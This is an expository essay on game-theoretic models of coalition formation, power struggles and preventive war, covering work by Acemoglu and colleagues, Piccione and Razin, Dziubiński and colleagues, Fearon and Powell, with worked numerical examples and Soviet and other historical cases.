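- When Stalin died in March 1953, Beria became the most powerful man in the country. Within four months his colleagues removed him in a coup, and he was later tried and executed. Beria corresponds to the agent with ten units, whom the three weaker agents expel once the agent with 20 has gone.

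The members' behaviour in late 1952 also fits the theory. Stalin accused two old members, Molotov and Mikoyan, of being enemies of the people, but the others blocked a trial. If the loss of one member would have put all of them at Stalin's mercy, they had good reason to protect the two men.

This is weak evidence for the theory, however. Acemoglu and colleagues chose the five numbers to illustrate the argument and did not measure the members' power independently. With those numbers, the theory also predicts that Stalin would have ruled alone after the death of any weaker member, but the Politburo continued to exist. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that rivalry between two factions could explain the killings after Zhdanov's death just as well. The record better supports the model's assumption that members who lost a struggle rarely had a chance to return.

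The Soviet leadership of the 1920s is harder to reconcile with the theory, because agents in the model would have foreseen that Stalin would turn on his allies and would have refused to help him. Polborn and Polborn recount that Stalin allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky after Lenin's death in 1924, and then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev. Trotsky stayed out of the second struggle and was the next to lose his place. Stalin then turned on his remaining allies and removed them from the Politburo in 1929 and 1930.

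One possible explanation is that Stalin's partners did not look far enough ahead. In a follow-up paper, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin dispute Gordon Tullock's conjecture that juntas tend to end in the rule of one person. They find that juntas can last, but only if their members look far enough ahead. Another explanation, from Polborn and Polborn, is that even members who expect to fight each other later may join forces if the outcome of a fight is uncertain.

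### Destroying power to win trust

An agent that is too strong for others to trust may gain by making itself weaker. For example, an agent with 10 units facing rivals with 3, 4 and 5 would get nothing, but if it destroyed 5.5 of its units, it would join the ruling coalition and receive 39 percent of the spoils. The others would have to see that the units were gone for good, because they would still be afraid if they suspected it had only hidden them.

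*Elite Persistence, Power Struggles, and Coalition Dynamics* (Fan, 2019) extends a model of repeated coalition formation, in which agents eliminate each other and cannot make formal commitments, by letting agents "burn" some of their own power. Doing so can commit them to a smaller ruling circle. Outsiders can respond by giving up power before the others act against them.

If power is fixed, none of the three agents with 3, 4 and 5 units is expelled. But if the agent with 4 burns one unit, it becomes exactly as strong as the agent with 3. Neither can then expel the other, and their combined six units are enough to expel the agent with 5. Each then gets half of the spoils, up from 33 percent for the agent that burned a unit and 25 percent for the other.

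The agent with 5 can prevent this if it moves first and burns four of its units. The agent with 4 then has half of the total power and spoils, so it gains nothing by making itself equal to the agent with 3. The agent that started with 5 survives with an eighth of the spoils. The outcome depends largely on who moves first, because the agent with 5 could instead burn two units and join the agent with 3 against the agent with 4.

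In this example, the weak survive but power ends up more concentrated, as Fan finds more generally. Fan also finds that a small elite stays in control after changes in the distribution of power, provided its members remain committed to one another. The elite's control is weaker if outsiders are productive or the society faces an external threat. Surprisingly, an external arbitrator does not weaken it.

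A dominant agent may save itself from its rivals by burning power, but it usually loses its dominance in the process. The agent that goes from ten units to 4.5 is no longer the strongest of the four, and it gives up any prospect of controlling everything by force.

### When agents compete for rank

The strongest agent's prospects also depend on what the agents are competing for. In *Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009), the agents, which may be individuals or close-knit groups such as families or factions, care only about their rank in society. Everyone in a stronger coalition ranks above everyone in a weaker one, and members of the same coalition rank by their own power.

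Suppose seven agents, numbered from strongest to weakest, have almost equal power, so that a larger coalition always beats a smaller one. They form the coalitions {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 6} and {4}. Agent 1 ranks first, followed by 3, 5, 7, 2, 6 and 4.

Agents 3, 5 and 7 might want to leave agent 1 behind, because they would still be the largest coalition and each would move up one place. But agents 1, 2, 4 and 6 could then unite against them and take the top four places, leaving agents 3, 5 and 7 at the bottom. No remaining coalition could undo this, so the three are better off staying with agent 1.

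Piccione and Razin call a rebellion durable if every rebel gains and no durable response by outsiders would leave any rebel worse off than before. An arrangement of coalitions is stable if no durable rebellion is possible. They assume that the rebels take no part in the response that immediately follows, which they think is natural if the response is a retaliation.

A demanding test of stability is whether an arrangement of coalitions holds whatever the exact power of each coalition, as long as the ranking of individual agents stays the same and power combines in a consistent way. The test is this demanding because a group's power is usually harder to judge than an individual's. Essentially only one pattern passes. With agents numbered from strongest to weakest, the odd-numbered agents form the leading coalition, the rest are renumbered from 1, and the new odd-numbered agents form the next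 coalition, until no agents are left. Eight agents, for example, form {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 6}, {4} and {8}. The pattern can vary only in where the weakest agent goes, since it may join a higher coalition.

The leading coalition in this pattern is always stronger than all the coalitions below it together, so a united challenge from them would fail. With seven agents, the leading coalition is 1, 3, 5 and 7. Agent 1 is stronger than 2, 3 is stronger than 4, and 5 is stronger than 6, so the coalition would be stronger than 2, 4 and 6 together even without 7. Its members also have no reason to join a challenge. Agent 3, for example, is second in its own coalition and would also be second in a coalition with 2, 4 and 6.

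Agent 1 always ranks first in this pattern, even if it is far from predominant. If it disappears, agents 2, 4 and 6 form the leading coalition, and its partners, agents 3, 5 and 7, fall to the last three places. The partners therefore have a good reason to protect agent 1, while the outsiders have a good reason to remove it.

Acemoglu and colleagues' theory gives a different result for eight nearly equal agents, in which the seven weakest expel the strongest. Each agent wants weak partners because they will leave it a large share of the spoils, and it need not fear an agent it has expelled. In Piccione and Razin's model, by contrast, losers keep their power and can join a counterattack.

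The strongest agent's position is secure partly because the stability test is demanding. An arrangement has to remain stable even if agent 1 is stronger than all the others combined, and no arrangement that ranks agent 1 lower could. If the agents are known to be nearly equal in strength, other arrangements may also be stable. The leading coalition must then leave out at least one of the three strongest agents, though not necessarily agent 1.

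### What if partners could bind themselves?

Binding agreements would remove much of the protection that mistrust gives the strongest agent. In their earlier version of the theory, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a game in which some agents can merge permanently into a party before the struggle begins. The party acts as a single agent, so its members cannot turn on one another. In this game, the winning coalition with the least total power takes over, because its members get the largest possible shares. The table compares the outcomes under majority rule.

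| Agents' power | Ruling coalition without binding agreements | Ruling coalition with binding agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 30, 25 | All three | 30, 25 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | 2, 10 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five | 3, 4, 5, 10 |

Two of the strongest agents in the table are safe only because their rivals cannot trust each other. But the strongest agent can also benefit from making binding promises. When the four agents have 2, 4, 7 and 10 units, the strongest can promise the weakest safety, and the two of them need nobody else. The strongest agent's share of the spoils then rises from 48 to 83 percent.

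Partners may be able to keep their coalition together without merging if they can give power to one another. Acemoglu and colleagues consider cases where everyone would otherwise stay in power under majority rule. They show that if the least powerful winning coalition has at least three members, those members can redistribute power among themselves so that their coalition becomes self-enforcing and all of them gain. A coalition of unequal rivals is therefore less fragile than it looks if its stronger members can and will share their power before they attack.

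Some kinds of agents may be better able than others to bind themselves to an agreement. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a paper on agreements nested within larger agreements, treats each coalition as a single player whose members jointly maximize their payoff. It defends this simplification only for settings where enforcement is credible, and it includes settings with artificial agents in that group. If AI agents can make binding commitments, a dominant one has less reason to rely on its rivals' mistrust of each other to break up their coalition.

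### What if losers could return?

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that expelled agents never come back, mainly to keep the model tractable. They call relaxing this assumption one of the two most important tasks for later research.

Suppose the agents with 30 and 25 units have expelled the one with 45, but it still has its power and can return if someone invites it. If the agent with 30 attacks its partner, the partner can invite the expelled agent back, and together they have 70 units against 30. This risk might stop the agent with 30 from attacking. The agent with 25 would then have less reason to refuse the alliance in the first place, so the possibility of a return could help the coalition against the strongest agent.

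The strongest agent could undermine the coalition by making offers of its own. It might promise to help either partner against the other, and each would have to worry that the other will accept. Accepting would leave a partner alone with a stronger agent, so only a desperate or short-sighted one would do it unless the promise was binding.

In *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, Jandoc (2016) distinguishes games in which losers die from games in which they survive, and also lets the winners' power change with their share of the prize. When power changes this way, in some cases no rule for choosing coalitions can guarantee that they are self-enforcing. The trio with 3, 4 and 5 units shows how gains in power can break up a coalition. If its members take over the ten units of the agent they expelled and divide them in proportion to their power, the balance among them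 stays the same. But if the agent with 5 gets seven and the others get 1.5 each, it has 12 units against their combined 10 and can expel them both.

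## What changes when the outcome of a fight is uncertain?

In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, a weak agent refuses to help remove the strongest because its partner is certain to expel it afterwards. If the partner had only a 60% chance of winning that second fight, the weak agent might take the risk. Uncertainty also means that the strongest agent can lose to a single weaker rival. The size of these effects depends on how decisive the contest is (m).

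### What a fight is worth

Suppose agents with 60 and 40 units fight, and the winner takes all 100. If m is 2, the stronger side has a 0.69 chance of winning, so it ends up with 69 units on average, nine more than it started with. If m is 0.5, it ends up with only 55 on average, five fewer than it started with. The stronger side gains on average whenever m is above 1 and loses to the weaker side whenever m is below 1. When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, so neither gains on average.

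These differences add up over repeated conflicts. Hirshleifer noted that Tullock's formula can also describe the share of a prize that each side wins. If the two agents repeatedly divide their 100 units this way, the stronger agent's holdings rise from 60 units to 69, 84, 96 and then 99.8 when m is 2, and fall to 55, 53 and then 51 when m is 0.5. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, report a similar result by the political scientist James Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory. One state ends up with all the territory if fighting favours the larger side, and the two end up with equal amounts if fighting favours the smaller side.

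Hirshleifer studied the same question in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, where contestants divide their effort between producing things and fighting over them. He found that several rivals can coexist only if m is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Dziubiński and colleagues put his upper limit on m at 1.

It is unclear whether m is above or below this limit in real conflicts. Economists usually assume that m is at most 1, but Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, explain that this ensures their models have an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. The assumption is a mathematical convenience and isn't evidence about war. Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear evidence either way, but they cite the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who observed that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost. Tullock's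 formula gives such an army a 0.80 chance of winning if m is 2 and a 0.94 chance if m is 4, so Clausewitz's observation suggests a value well above 1.

Which side benefits from fighting may also change as the contestants grow. Under Hirshleifer's difference formula, fighting favours the poorer side when both are small and the richer side when both are large. With the steepness he used in one example, a fight between sides with 60 and 40 units is worth 69 units to the richer side, more than the 60 it already has. A fight between sides with 12 and 8 units is worth 10.8 to the richer side, less than the 12 it already has. An agent that gains nothing from attacking its rivals today may therefore gain from it later, even if all of them grow at the same rate.

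Some agents also fight better than others with the same resources, perhaps because of technology or geography. Skaperdas and Vaidya represent this advantage by a number ψ, the agent's chance of beating an opponent of equal size. An outnumbered agent needs less of an advantage when the contest is noisier, meaning m is lower. If m is 2, an agent with 45 units would have an even chance against a united force of 55 if its ψ were 0.6. If m is 10, it would need a ψ of 0.88.

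### Why even the weakest attack when m is above 1

Dziubiński and colleagues study a game in which each ruler has a kingdom with some resources and can attack only its neighbours. In each round, a randomly chosen ruler either stays at peace or attacks one or more others in succession, using all its resources each time. The winner takes the loser's resources and borders, and the loser is out of the game. If the chosen ruler stays at peace, another is chosen at random. The game ends when no ruler wants to attack. Rulers look ahead and try to maximize the resources they expect to hold at the end.

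Let p(x, y) be the chance that a ruler with x units beats one with y. Dziubiński and colleagues call fighting "rich rewarding" if the richer side always gains from it on average:

(x + y) · p(x, y) > x whenever x > y

They call it "poor rewarding" if the same inequality holds whenever x < y. Tullock's formula is rich rewarding when m is above 1 and poor rewarding when m is below 1.

When fighting is rich rewarding and at least three rulers remain, every ruler, even the poorest, attacks at the first opportunity. Once two are left, the richer attacks the poorer. One ruler ends up with everything, as long as a chain of neighbours connects all the kingdoms.

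For example, suppose the agents with 45, 30 and 25 units are all neighbours and m is 2. If the strongest agent attacks the agent with 25 and then the agent with 30, it wins both fights with probability 0.65. It ends up with 65 units on average, so it prefers attacking to peace. It also has a reason to attack soon, because if its two rivals fought each other first, it would face a single opponent with 55 units and have only a 0.40 chance of winning.

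The weakest agent would rather have peace. It has 25 units now, and if it attacks the agent with 30 and then the strongest, it can expect to end up with 24.5. But the strongest agent will attack as soon as it can, and the weakest could then expect only about 20. The weakest therefore attacks first.

The following table applies the model to these three agents and shows each agent's chance of ending up with everything.

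| Decisiveness (m) | Who moves first | Agent with 45 | Agent with 30 | Agent with 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The strongest | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Either rival | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 10 | The strongest | Over 0.99 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| 10 | Either rival | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

If each agent is equally likely to move first, the strongest has a 0.48 chance of hegemony when m is 2, slightly more than its share of the resources. When m is 10, its chance falls to 0.41, while the agent with 30 units has a 0.51 chance. That agent can absorb the weakest and then attack the strongest with 55 units. It also benefits when the weakest moves first, because the weakest would rather attack it than the strongest, and usually loses.

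Dziubiński and colleagues call an agent strong if it can attack all the others in an order that makes it richer than its opponent at every step. The agents with 45 and 30 units are both strong, and the agent with 25 is weak. As m grows, a weak agent's chance of hegemony falls to zero, while each strong agent keeps at least an equal share of the chances. Starting with the most resources is therefore less of an advantage than it seems. They also find that these wars tend to shift resources from the richest and poorest agents to those in the middle.

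Attackers in this game can fight through a series of rivals before anyone else responds. In another version, rulers can make only one attack at a time. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that this version still leads to hegemony if only one ruler is strong. It also did so in all their numerical examples with several strong rulers. Slowing attackers down did not help their rivals, and in examples with ten kingdoms, the richest ruler did much better than in the original game.

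### Peace through fear of a wider war

When m is below 1, the poorer side gains from a fight on average, so weak rulers have a reason to attack strong ones. But they also have a reason to wait, because fighting one large opponent is better than fighting two smaller ones in succession. Dziubiński and colleagues show that this can lead to peace, hegemony, or a period of war followed by peace.

The fear that one fight will lead to others keeps the peace. Suppose m is 0.5 and an agent with 25 units borders three agents with ten each, who do not border one another. If one of the three attacked the central agent and the fighting stopped there, the attacker could expect 13.6 units. But the winner would hold 35 units, which would make it an attractive target for the other two. An attacker that has to fight all three opponents can expect only 9.4 units, so it stays at peace.

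This protection fails if one ruler is too rich. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that for any network of kingdoms, there is a level of wealth above which a ruler's neighbours will fight for its resources, even if they must then fight everyone else. In randomly generated examples, peace was more common when the rulers had similar resources.

The agents with 45, 30 and 25 units are already too unequal for peace when m is 0.5. The weakest can expect 25.8 units, slightly more than it has, if it attacks the strongest and then the agent with 30. The contest still ends in hegemony, but the strongest agent has only about a 0.35 chance of winning. A low m therefore makes the dominant agent less likely to win and gives it more reason to want peace, but it doesn't guarantee that rivals will coexist.

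### Defensive alliances and the cost of war

In the basic game, rulers don't help each other. Dziubiński and colleagues also consider a version in which, once chance has picked a potential attacker, the other rulers can form an alliance and pool their resources to defend any member it attacks. If m is very high and anyone can join, a ruler attacks only if it has more than all the others combined, so only a predominant ruler can achieve hegemony. The alliance can also deter an attack when m is lower. With m at 2, the agent with 45 units could expect only 40 from attacking an alliance with 55, so it prefers peace.

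Geography can prevent such an alliance. Suppose nine rulers stand in a row. The one in the middle has five units of resources, and the others have one each. If allies must be connected by a path that avoids the attacker, the four rulers on either side can pool only four units. The ruler in the middle can conquer one side and then the other, although it starts with only 38 percent of all resources. Dziubiński and colleagues show that there is no war if each neighbour of every ruler belongs to an alliance with more resources than that ruler. They do not examine whether rulers would want to join these alliances or keep their promises.

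War may also not be worthwhile if each fight destroys some fraction of the two sides' combined resources. When the agents have 45, 30 and 25 units and m is 2, the strongest still attacks if a fight destroys a tenth of those resources, but nobody attacks if it destroys a fifth. When m is 10, the strongest gains from attacking the weakest even if a fifth is destroyed, because it is almost certain to win. If a fight destroys at least half, no attack is worthwhile, whatever the value of m.

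With intermediate losses, the richer side attacks only opponents of intermediate size. A very poor opponent has too little to make up for the losses, and an opponent of similar size is too likely to win. A poor kingdom can therefore act as a buffer between two powerful ones. In one example, kingdoms with ten and nine units lie on either side of a small one, m is 16, and each fight destroys a fifth of the two sides' combined resources. If the small kingdom has less than 1.79 units, nobody attacks it. The ruler with ten could take it, but would then have at most 9.4 units left to fight the ruler with nine. If the two large kingdoms shared a border, the richer would attack the other.

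More destructive fighting can also cause a war. In the earlier example, with 25 units in the centre and ten in each of the three outer kingdoms, fear of a wider war kept the peace. If each fight destroys a fifth of the resources, further attacks after the first are no longer worthwhile. An outer ruler can then attack the centre without having to fight the others, and expects 10.8 units instead of the present ten.

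Risk aversion has a similar effect to a cost of war. When the strongest of the three agents attacks at m = 2, it has a 0.35 chance of losing everything. It prefers this gamble to a secure peace only if it values 100 units at least 1.55 times as much as 45. An agent that cares mainly about survival might not take the risk unless it expected another agent to attack first.

### Allies who expect to fight each other

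A coalition against the strongest agent can form even if its members know that they will fight each other afterwards. Polborn and Polborn show this in a model with three agents. In peace, the agents share the spoils in proportion to their power. Two of them can agree to attack the third, or one can attack another alone, and the third then decides whether to join either side or stay out. The losers are eliminated, but the winners do not absorb their power. Once two agents are left, they fight unless m is 1.

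Call the agents' powers x, y and z, from weakest to strongest. If the two weaker agents attack the strongest, the weakest ends up with everything if it wins two fights in a row, first with its partner and then against it. The probability of this is

(x + y)^m / [(x + y)^m + z^m] × x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Suppose three agents have powers 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. If m is 2, the two weaker agents together beat the strongest with probability 0.78, and the weakest then beats its partner with probability 0.48. Joining is worth about 0.38 to the weakest agent, more than the 0.32 it would get in peace. If m is 40, the allies are almost certain to win the first fight, but the weakest has only a 0.23 chance of winning the second, so it refuses to join. With these powers, the weakest agent is willing to join as long as m is below about 24.

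A refusal may not protect the strongest agent, because the middle agent can attack it alone. Once that happens, peace is no longer possible, and the weakest agent must choose between joining and staying out. If it stays out when m is 40, it will probably have to face the strongest agent next, and its chance of being the last one left is only 0.04. Joining raises that chance to 0.23, so it joins. The middle agent can foresee this and expects 0.77 from an attack, far more than the 0.33 it expects in peace.

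Polborn and Polborn show that for almost any trio in which nobody is predominant, an agent that starts a fight the others cannot stop will draw in the weakest agent once m is high enough. This undermines the protection that mistrust gives the strongest agent in Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, in which no agent can start such a fight.

In the same model, agents with 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 of total power fight very different conflicts depending on m. When m is 2, the strongest can attack the weakest without the middle agent interfering. The middle agent would have a 0.35 chance of winning everything if it helped the weakest, but it has a 0.37 chance if it stays out, because the weakest might beat the strongest alone. Both are better than the 0.30 it has in peace. The strongest agent's chance rises from 0.45 to 0.53, and the weakest agent's drops from 0.25 to 0.10. Together, the two weaker agents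 would beat the strongest more often than not, but the middle agent gains more by letting the strongest attack the weakest.

When m is 10, the strongest agent cannot attack safely. The middle agent would help the weakest, because otherwise the strongest would almost certainly eliminate the weakest and then attack the middle agent. However, the middle agent can safely attack the strongest, because the weakest joins the attack to avoid facing the strongest alone. The middle agent then wins everything with probability 0.76, and the strongest agent's chance falls to 0.12.

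Once m is above about 1.5, peace among these three agents is impossible. The strongest gains by starting a fight with the middle agent if the weakest would stay out, and the middle agent gains by starting one with the strongest if the weakest would join it. Polborn and Polborn find more generally that lasting peace among three agents is rare. It never occurs when m is below 1, because the weakest agent then gains by attacking both of the others, who do not unite against it. It almost never occurs when m is above 20, and between those values it requires particular divisions of power.

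Peace may be less fragile than their model implies, since the model leaves out risk aversion and, in its main version, any cost of war. But costs can also make peace more fragile. If they deter the last two agents from fighting each other, a weak agent has less to fear from its partner and more reason to join an attack on the third.

### Why allies may hold back

An agent's willingness to join an alliance depends on what will happen if it doesn't. *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) studies three contestants, each with a fixed amount of power, who fight over a single prize. Two of them ally against the third if and only if fighting has increasing returns, which in Tullock's formula means m is above 1. The allies are usually the two weaker contestants.

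The agent with 25 units shows how this fits with the reluctance of weak agents in Polborn and Polborn's model. If m is 2, it has a 0.246 chance of winning everything by allying with the agent with 30, which is slightly worse than a peaceful share of 0.25 but much better than its 0.18 chance if all three fight separately. It will therefore refuse to start a war against the strongest agent but will look for an ally if it believes war is coming.

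These models also assume that agents can use all their power without using up resources. If fighting does use up resources and each agent chooses how much effort to make, an alliance may be weaker than its members. Each ally uses its own resources but shares the benefits of victory, so each has a reason to free-ride by letting the other do the fighting. If the allies have to fight each other over the prize after winning it, they have even less reason to make an effort, because the second fight will use up much of the prize.

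Suppose three equally capable agents compete for a prize worth 100, m is 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. The table shows what happens if all three compete separately, if two ally and agree to split the prize equally, and if two ally but then have to fight each other over the prize.

| | Separate | Allies split the prize | Allies fight over the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort by each ally | 22 | 6 | 2 |
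| Effort by the third agent | 22 | 22 | 16 |
| Third agent's chance of winning | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Each ally's expected gain | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Third agent's expected gain | 11 | 44 | 64 |

When allies split the prize, they save effort but end up no better off than before the alliance. If they expect to fight each other over the prize, they end up much worse off. In both cases, the agent outside the alliance benefits most. A dominant agent might gain more from encouraging a coalition's members to quarrel over the prize than from preventing the coalition from forming.

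Free-riding is a smaller problem when m is above 1, because pooling then makes the allies' effort more effective. It disappears if each ally would commit everything it has anyway, and an agent that expects to be eliminated if it loses may well do that. Free-riding is therefore a greater danger to a coalition while the dominant agent's threat still seems distant or falls mainly on someone else.

Allies can also try to agree in advance on how to divide the spoils. *Stag hunt contests and alliance formation* finds that the threat of a fight over the spoils can help allies settle on a rule through simple bargaining. It also finds that the ability to form alliances sometimes leads to conflict where the parties could have reached a settlement. The agents most eager for an alliance may not be the most useful allies. In laboratory contests, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that weakly motivated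 players had an incentive to join alliances and free-ride, while strongly motivated players preferred to stand alone.

Rivals of a dominant agent can sometimes help each other without fighting side by side or sharing a prize. *The Robustness of 'Enemy-of-My-Enemy-is-My-Friend' Alliances* examines two players who compete against the same opponent in separate contests. When each side's chance of winning a contest equals its share of the resources committed to it (m = 1), one of the two players may gain by giving resources to the other before the fighting starts.

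Suppose an agent with 50 units fights one rival with 49 units and another with one unit, over two equally valuable prizes. The agent does best to send 38.5 units against the first rival and 11.5 against the second, which gives the rivals chances of winning of 0.56 and 0.08. If the first rival gives four units to the second, the agent has to shift units toward the strengthened second rival, and sends 30 and 20 instead. The rivals' chances rise to 0.60 and 0.20. The first rival gains even though it has given away resources and cares nothing about the second, so such help doesn't require the two to trust each other with the prizes.

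## Does stockpiling resources secure control or provoke opposition?

An agent with 45 units whose rivals hold 55 between them needs just over ten more to become predominant. It could try to gain them without fighting by investing in, for example, factories, research or computer chips that will bring it more power later. But it cannot defend itself with resources it has invested, and rivals who see it growing have a reason to attack before it gets stronger, which political scientists call a preventive attack.

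### Investing while others can attack

Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *Preventive War and the Balance of Power*, extend their earlier model to agents that grow at different rates. In the first of two periods, each agent decides how much to invest and how much to keep for defence. In the second, the investments have grown and each agent can use everything it has. An agent therefore has to be safe in the first period with only what it kept, and in the second against rivals that have also grown.

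Suppose A, B, C and D have 120, 80, 60 and 40 units. A and B have a growth rate of 1, so each unit they invest becomes two, while C and D have a growth rate of 0.5, so each unit they invest becomes one and a half. The table shows the results of applying the tests from Niou and Ordeshook's earlier model to four sets of choices.

| Invested by A, B, C, D | Kept for defence | Second period | Result |
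|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 0, 0, 0 | 40, 80, 60, 40 | 200, 80, 60, 40 | A would become predominant, so its rivals attack first |
| 0, 40, 30, 0 | 120, 40, 30, 40 | 120, 120, 75, 40 | A can beat all the others in the first period |
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | 80, 80, 60, 40 | 160, 80, 60, 40 | The others can eliminate D in the first period |
| 60, 40, 30, 20 | 60, 40, 30, 20 | 180, 120, 75, 50 | Everyone is safe in both periods |

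In the first case, A's investment gives its rivals both a motive and an opportunity to attack. A will be able to overpower them in the second period, when it has 200 units against their 180, but for now it has only 40 units to defend itself. All three rivals gain from attacking at once, provided they divide A's resources so that none of them ends up with more than half.

A avoids this danger if it will have no more than half of all resources in the second period, which requires

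A's investment ≤ 60 + B's investment + ½ × (C's investment + D's investment)

If nobody else invests, A can invest 60 units. If B invests 40, A's limit rises to 100. Investments by C and D raise the limit by only half as much because they grow more slowly.

The amount the rivals can safely invest is also limited. In the second case they invest 70 units between them, which leaves 110 for defence against A's 120, so A can take everything before their investments pay off, even though it has not grown. To prevent this, the rivals together can invest at most 60 units more than A does.

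D's safety depends on how much the other agents invest. D can bargain for its survival when it is essential. As long as A has kept the most units and D the fewest, D is essential only if A and D together have kept at least as many units as B and C together. If nobody else invests, D can safely invest 20. If A invests 20, D cannot safely invest anything. If A invests 40, any two of the larger agents can win without D, so D is in danger even if it keeps all its units. If B then also invests 20, D is safe again.

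When everyone invests half, A's share of all resources rises only from 40 to 42 percent. But if everyone did this in every period, A would become predominant after six rounds of growth. After five, its rivals together would still have 913 units to A's 911, so rivals who look only one period ahead would have no reason to attack before then. Attacking then would be soon enough if the stronger side always won. With a decisiveness of 2, however, their chance of beating A would already have fallen from 0.69 to 0.50, so they would do better to attack early.

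### Why a rising agent cannot promise restraint

War destroys resources, so a rising agent and its rivals could both gain from an agreement that let the agent grow in return for its promise to treat them well. But nobody can hold the rising agent to that promise, as Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Once it is stronger, it can demand more, and its rivals will have to accept or fight at worse odds than before.

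The rivals may therefore attack even if they understand the rising agent's strength and motives perfectly and do not expect it ever to attack them. In Fearon's account, they fear the peace terms they will have to accept later. Fearon gives the example of the war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have gone on to invade the United States, but control of much of the Gulf's oil would have given it considerable bargaining power.

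*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for such a war. In its model, two agents share a prize in every period. Either can instead start a war, which destroys part of every present and future prize and gives the rest to the winner. Neither agent will accept less in peace than it expects from war. Each values a prize one period away at a fraction δ of the same prize today.

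To prevent an attack, the rising agent can give up the whole of this period's prize. It can also promise its rival part of the later prizes, but only what will be left after the rising agent takes as much as it could then get by fighting. The rival attacks if even this is too little:

rival's value of war now > this period's prize + δ × (value of all prizes from next period on − rising agent's value of war next period)

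For example, let the prize be 100 in each period and the discount factor δ be 0.9, so that present and future prizes are together worth 1,000. War destroys a tenth of their value. The rising agent would win a war fought now with probability 0.4, and a war fought in any later period with probability 0.6.

The rival can expect 540 from war now (0.6 × 900). In the next period, the rising agent could get 540 from war, which leaves at most 460 for the rival, worth 414 today. Even with the whole of this period's prize, the best credible offer is worth only 514, so the rival attacks, although the war destroys 100 that the two could have shared.

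A slower rise would not have led to war. If the rising agent's chance of winning were 0.5 in the next period and 0.6 in the period after, the rival could have the whole prize twice before its share fell to 46. Those shares would be worth about 563 in total, more than the rival could expect from fighting. If both agents are very patient, a sudden rise leads to war when the probability of winning increases by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction that war destroys. This threshold is 0.11 if war destroys a tenth and 0.25 if it destroys a fifth.

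Small steps also protect an agent that grows at its rivals' expense. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is a source of military strength. If a small concession always shifts power by only a small amount, the states never fight. One state takes a little territory at a time, and the other is always barely willing to concede it.

Fighting can start if one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, brings a sudden jump in power. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. Fearon's article describes a case that may fit this pattern. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because Finnish leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

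A rising agent may also avoid an attack by giving away some of the resources that would make it strong. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was supposed to let others gain some too.

In the four-agent example, A could invest 80 units and immediately hand five of them to B, where they would double to ten. A would then have 190 units in the second period, exactly as many as its three rivals together. The transfer is safer for the rivals than a promise because A gives up the units before it becomes strong. The choice of recipient matters because C would turn the five units into only 7.5, and A would still be predominant.

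Fearon applies this argument to the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not credibly promise that once it was stronger, it would not oppose Austria in the Balkans. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk war, but probably did not cause the war by itself.

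Both models have only two sides, so the rivals count as a single agent. Separate rivals may each hope that the others will do the fighting, and they are easier to satisfy one at a time. In the numerical example, the rising agent could offer at most 514, less than the 540 its rival expected from war. If that rival were a coalition of two equal agents, each would expect only 270, and the rising agent could offer one of them much more than that to stay out.

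Rivals may also attack an agent that is no longer growing. Powell notes that deterring a strong opponent forever can use up more resources than trying to get rid of it. In the same example, if deterrence used up 15 of every 100 units, the total would be worth 150 today, compared with the 100 that a war would destroy.

### Hiding the build-up

An agent whose growth would provoke an attack has a reason to hide it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies states that can choose whether to gain power through military investment. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the build-up and there is peace. If they can't, a state may be tempted to build up secretly and present them with a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

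In the earlier example, the rival might attack on suspicion alone. Suppose it cannot tell whether the other agent is secretly raising its chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.6. If there is no secret build-up, the rival can keep 60 units in every period, worth 600 today. If there is one, the rival gets 60 now and at most 46 in each later period, worth 474. War now is worth 540 to the rival, so it should attack if it thinks a build-up is more than about 48 percent likely. If war destroyed only a twentieth of the prizes, that threshold would fall to about 20 percent.

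Rivals may attack even an agent that has built nothing. For example, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

Secrecy also cannot protect every agent that hoards resources. If rivals never attacked on suspicion, any agent that could hide its build-up would have reason to start one. But if rivals expected every such agent to do so, they would always attack. So it is likely that agents sometimes build up in secret and that rivals sometimes attack an agent that is not building up.

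*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) finds that states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. The uncertainty probably helps a state in bargaining, because an opponent who knows exactly how strong it is can offer it just enough to keep it from fighting.

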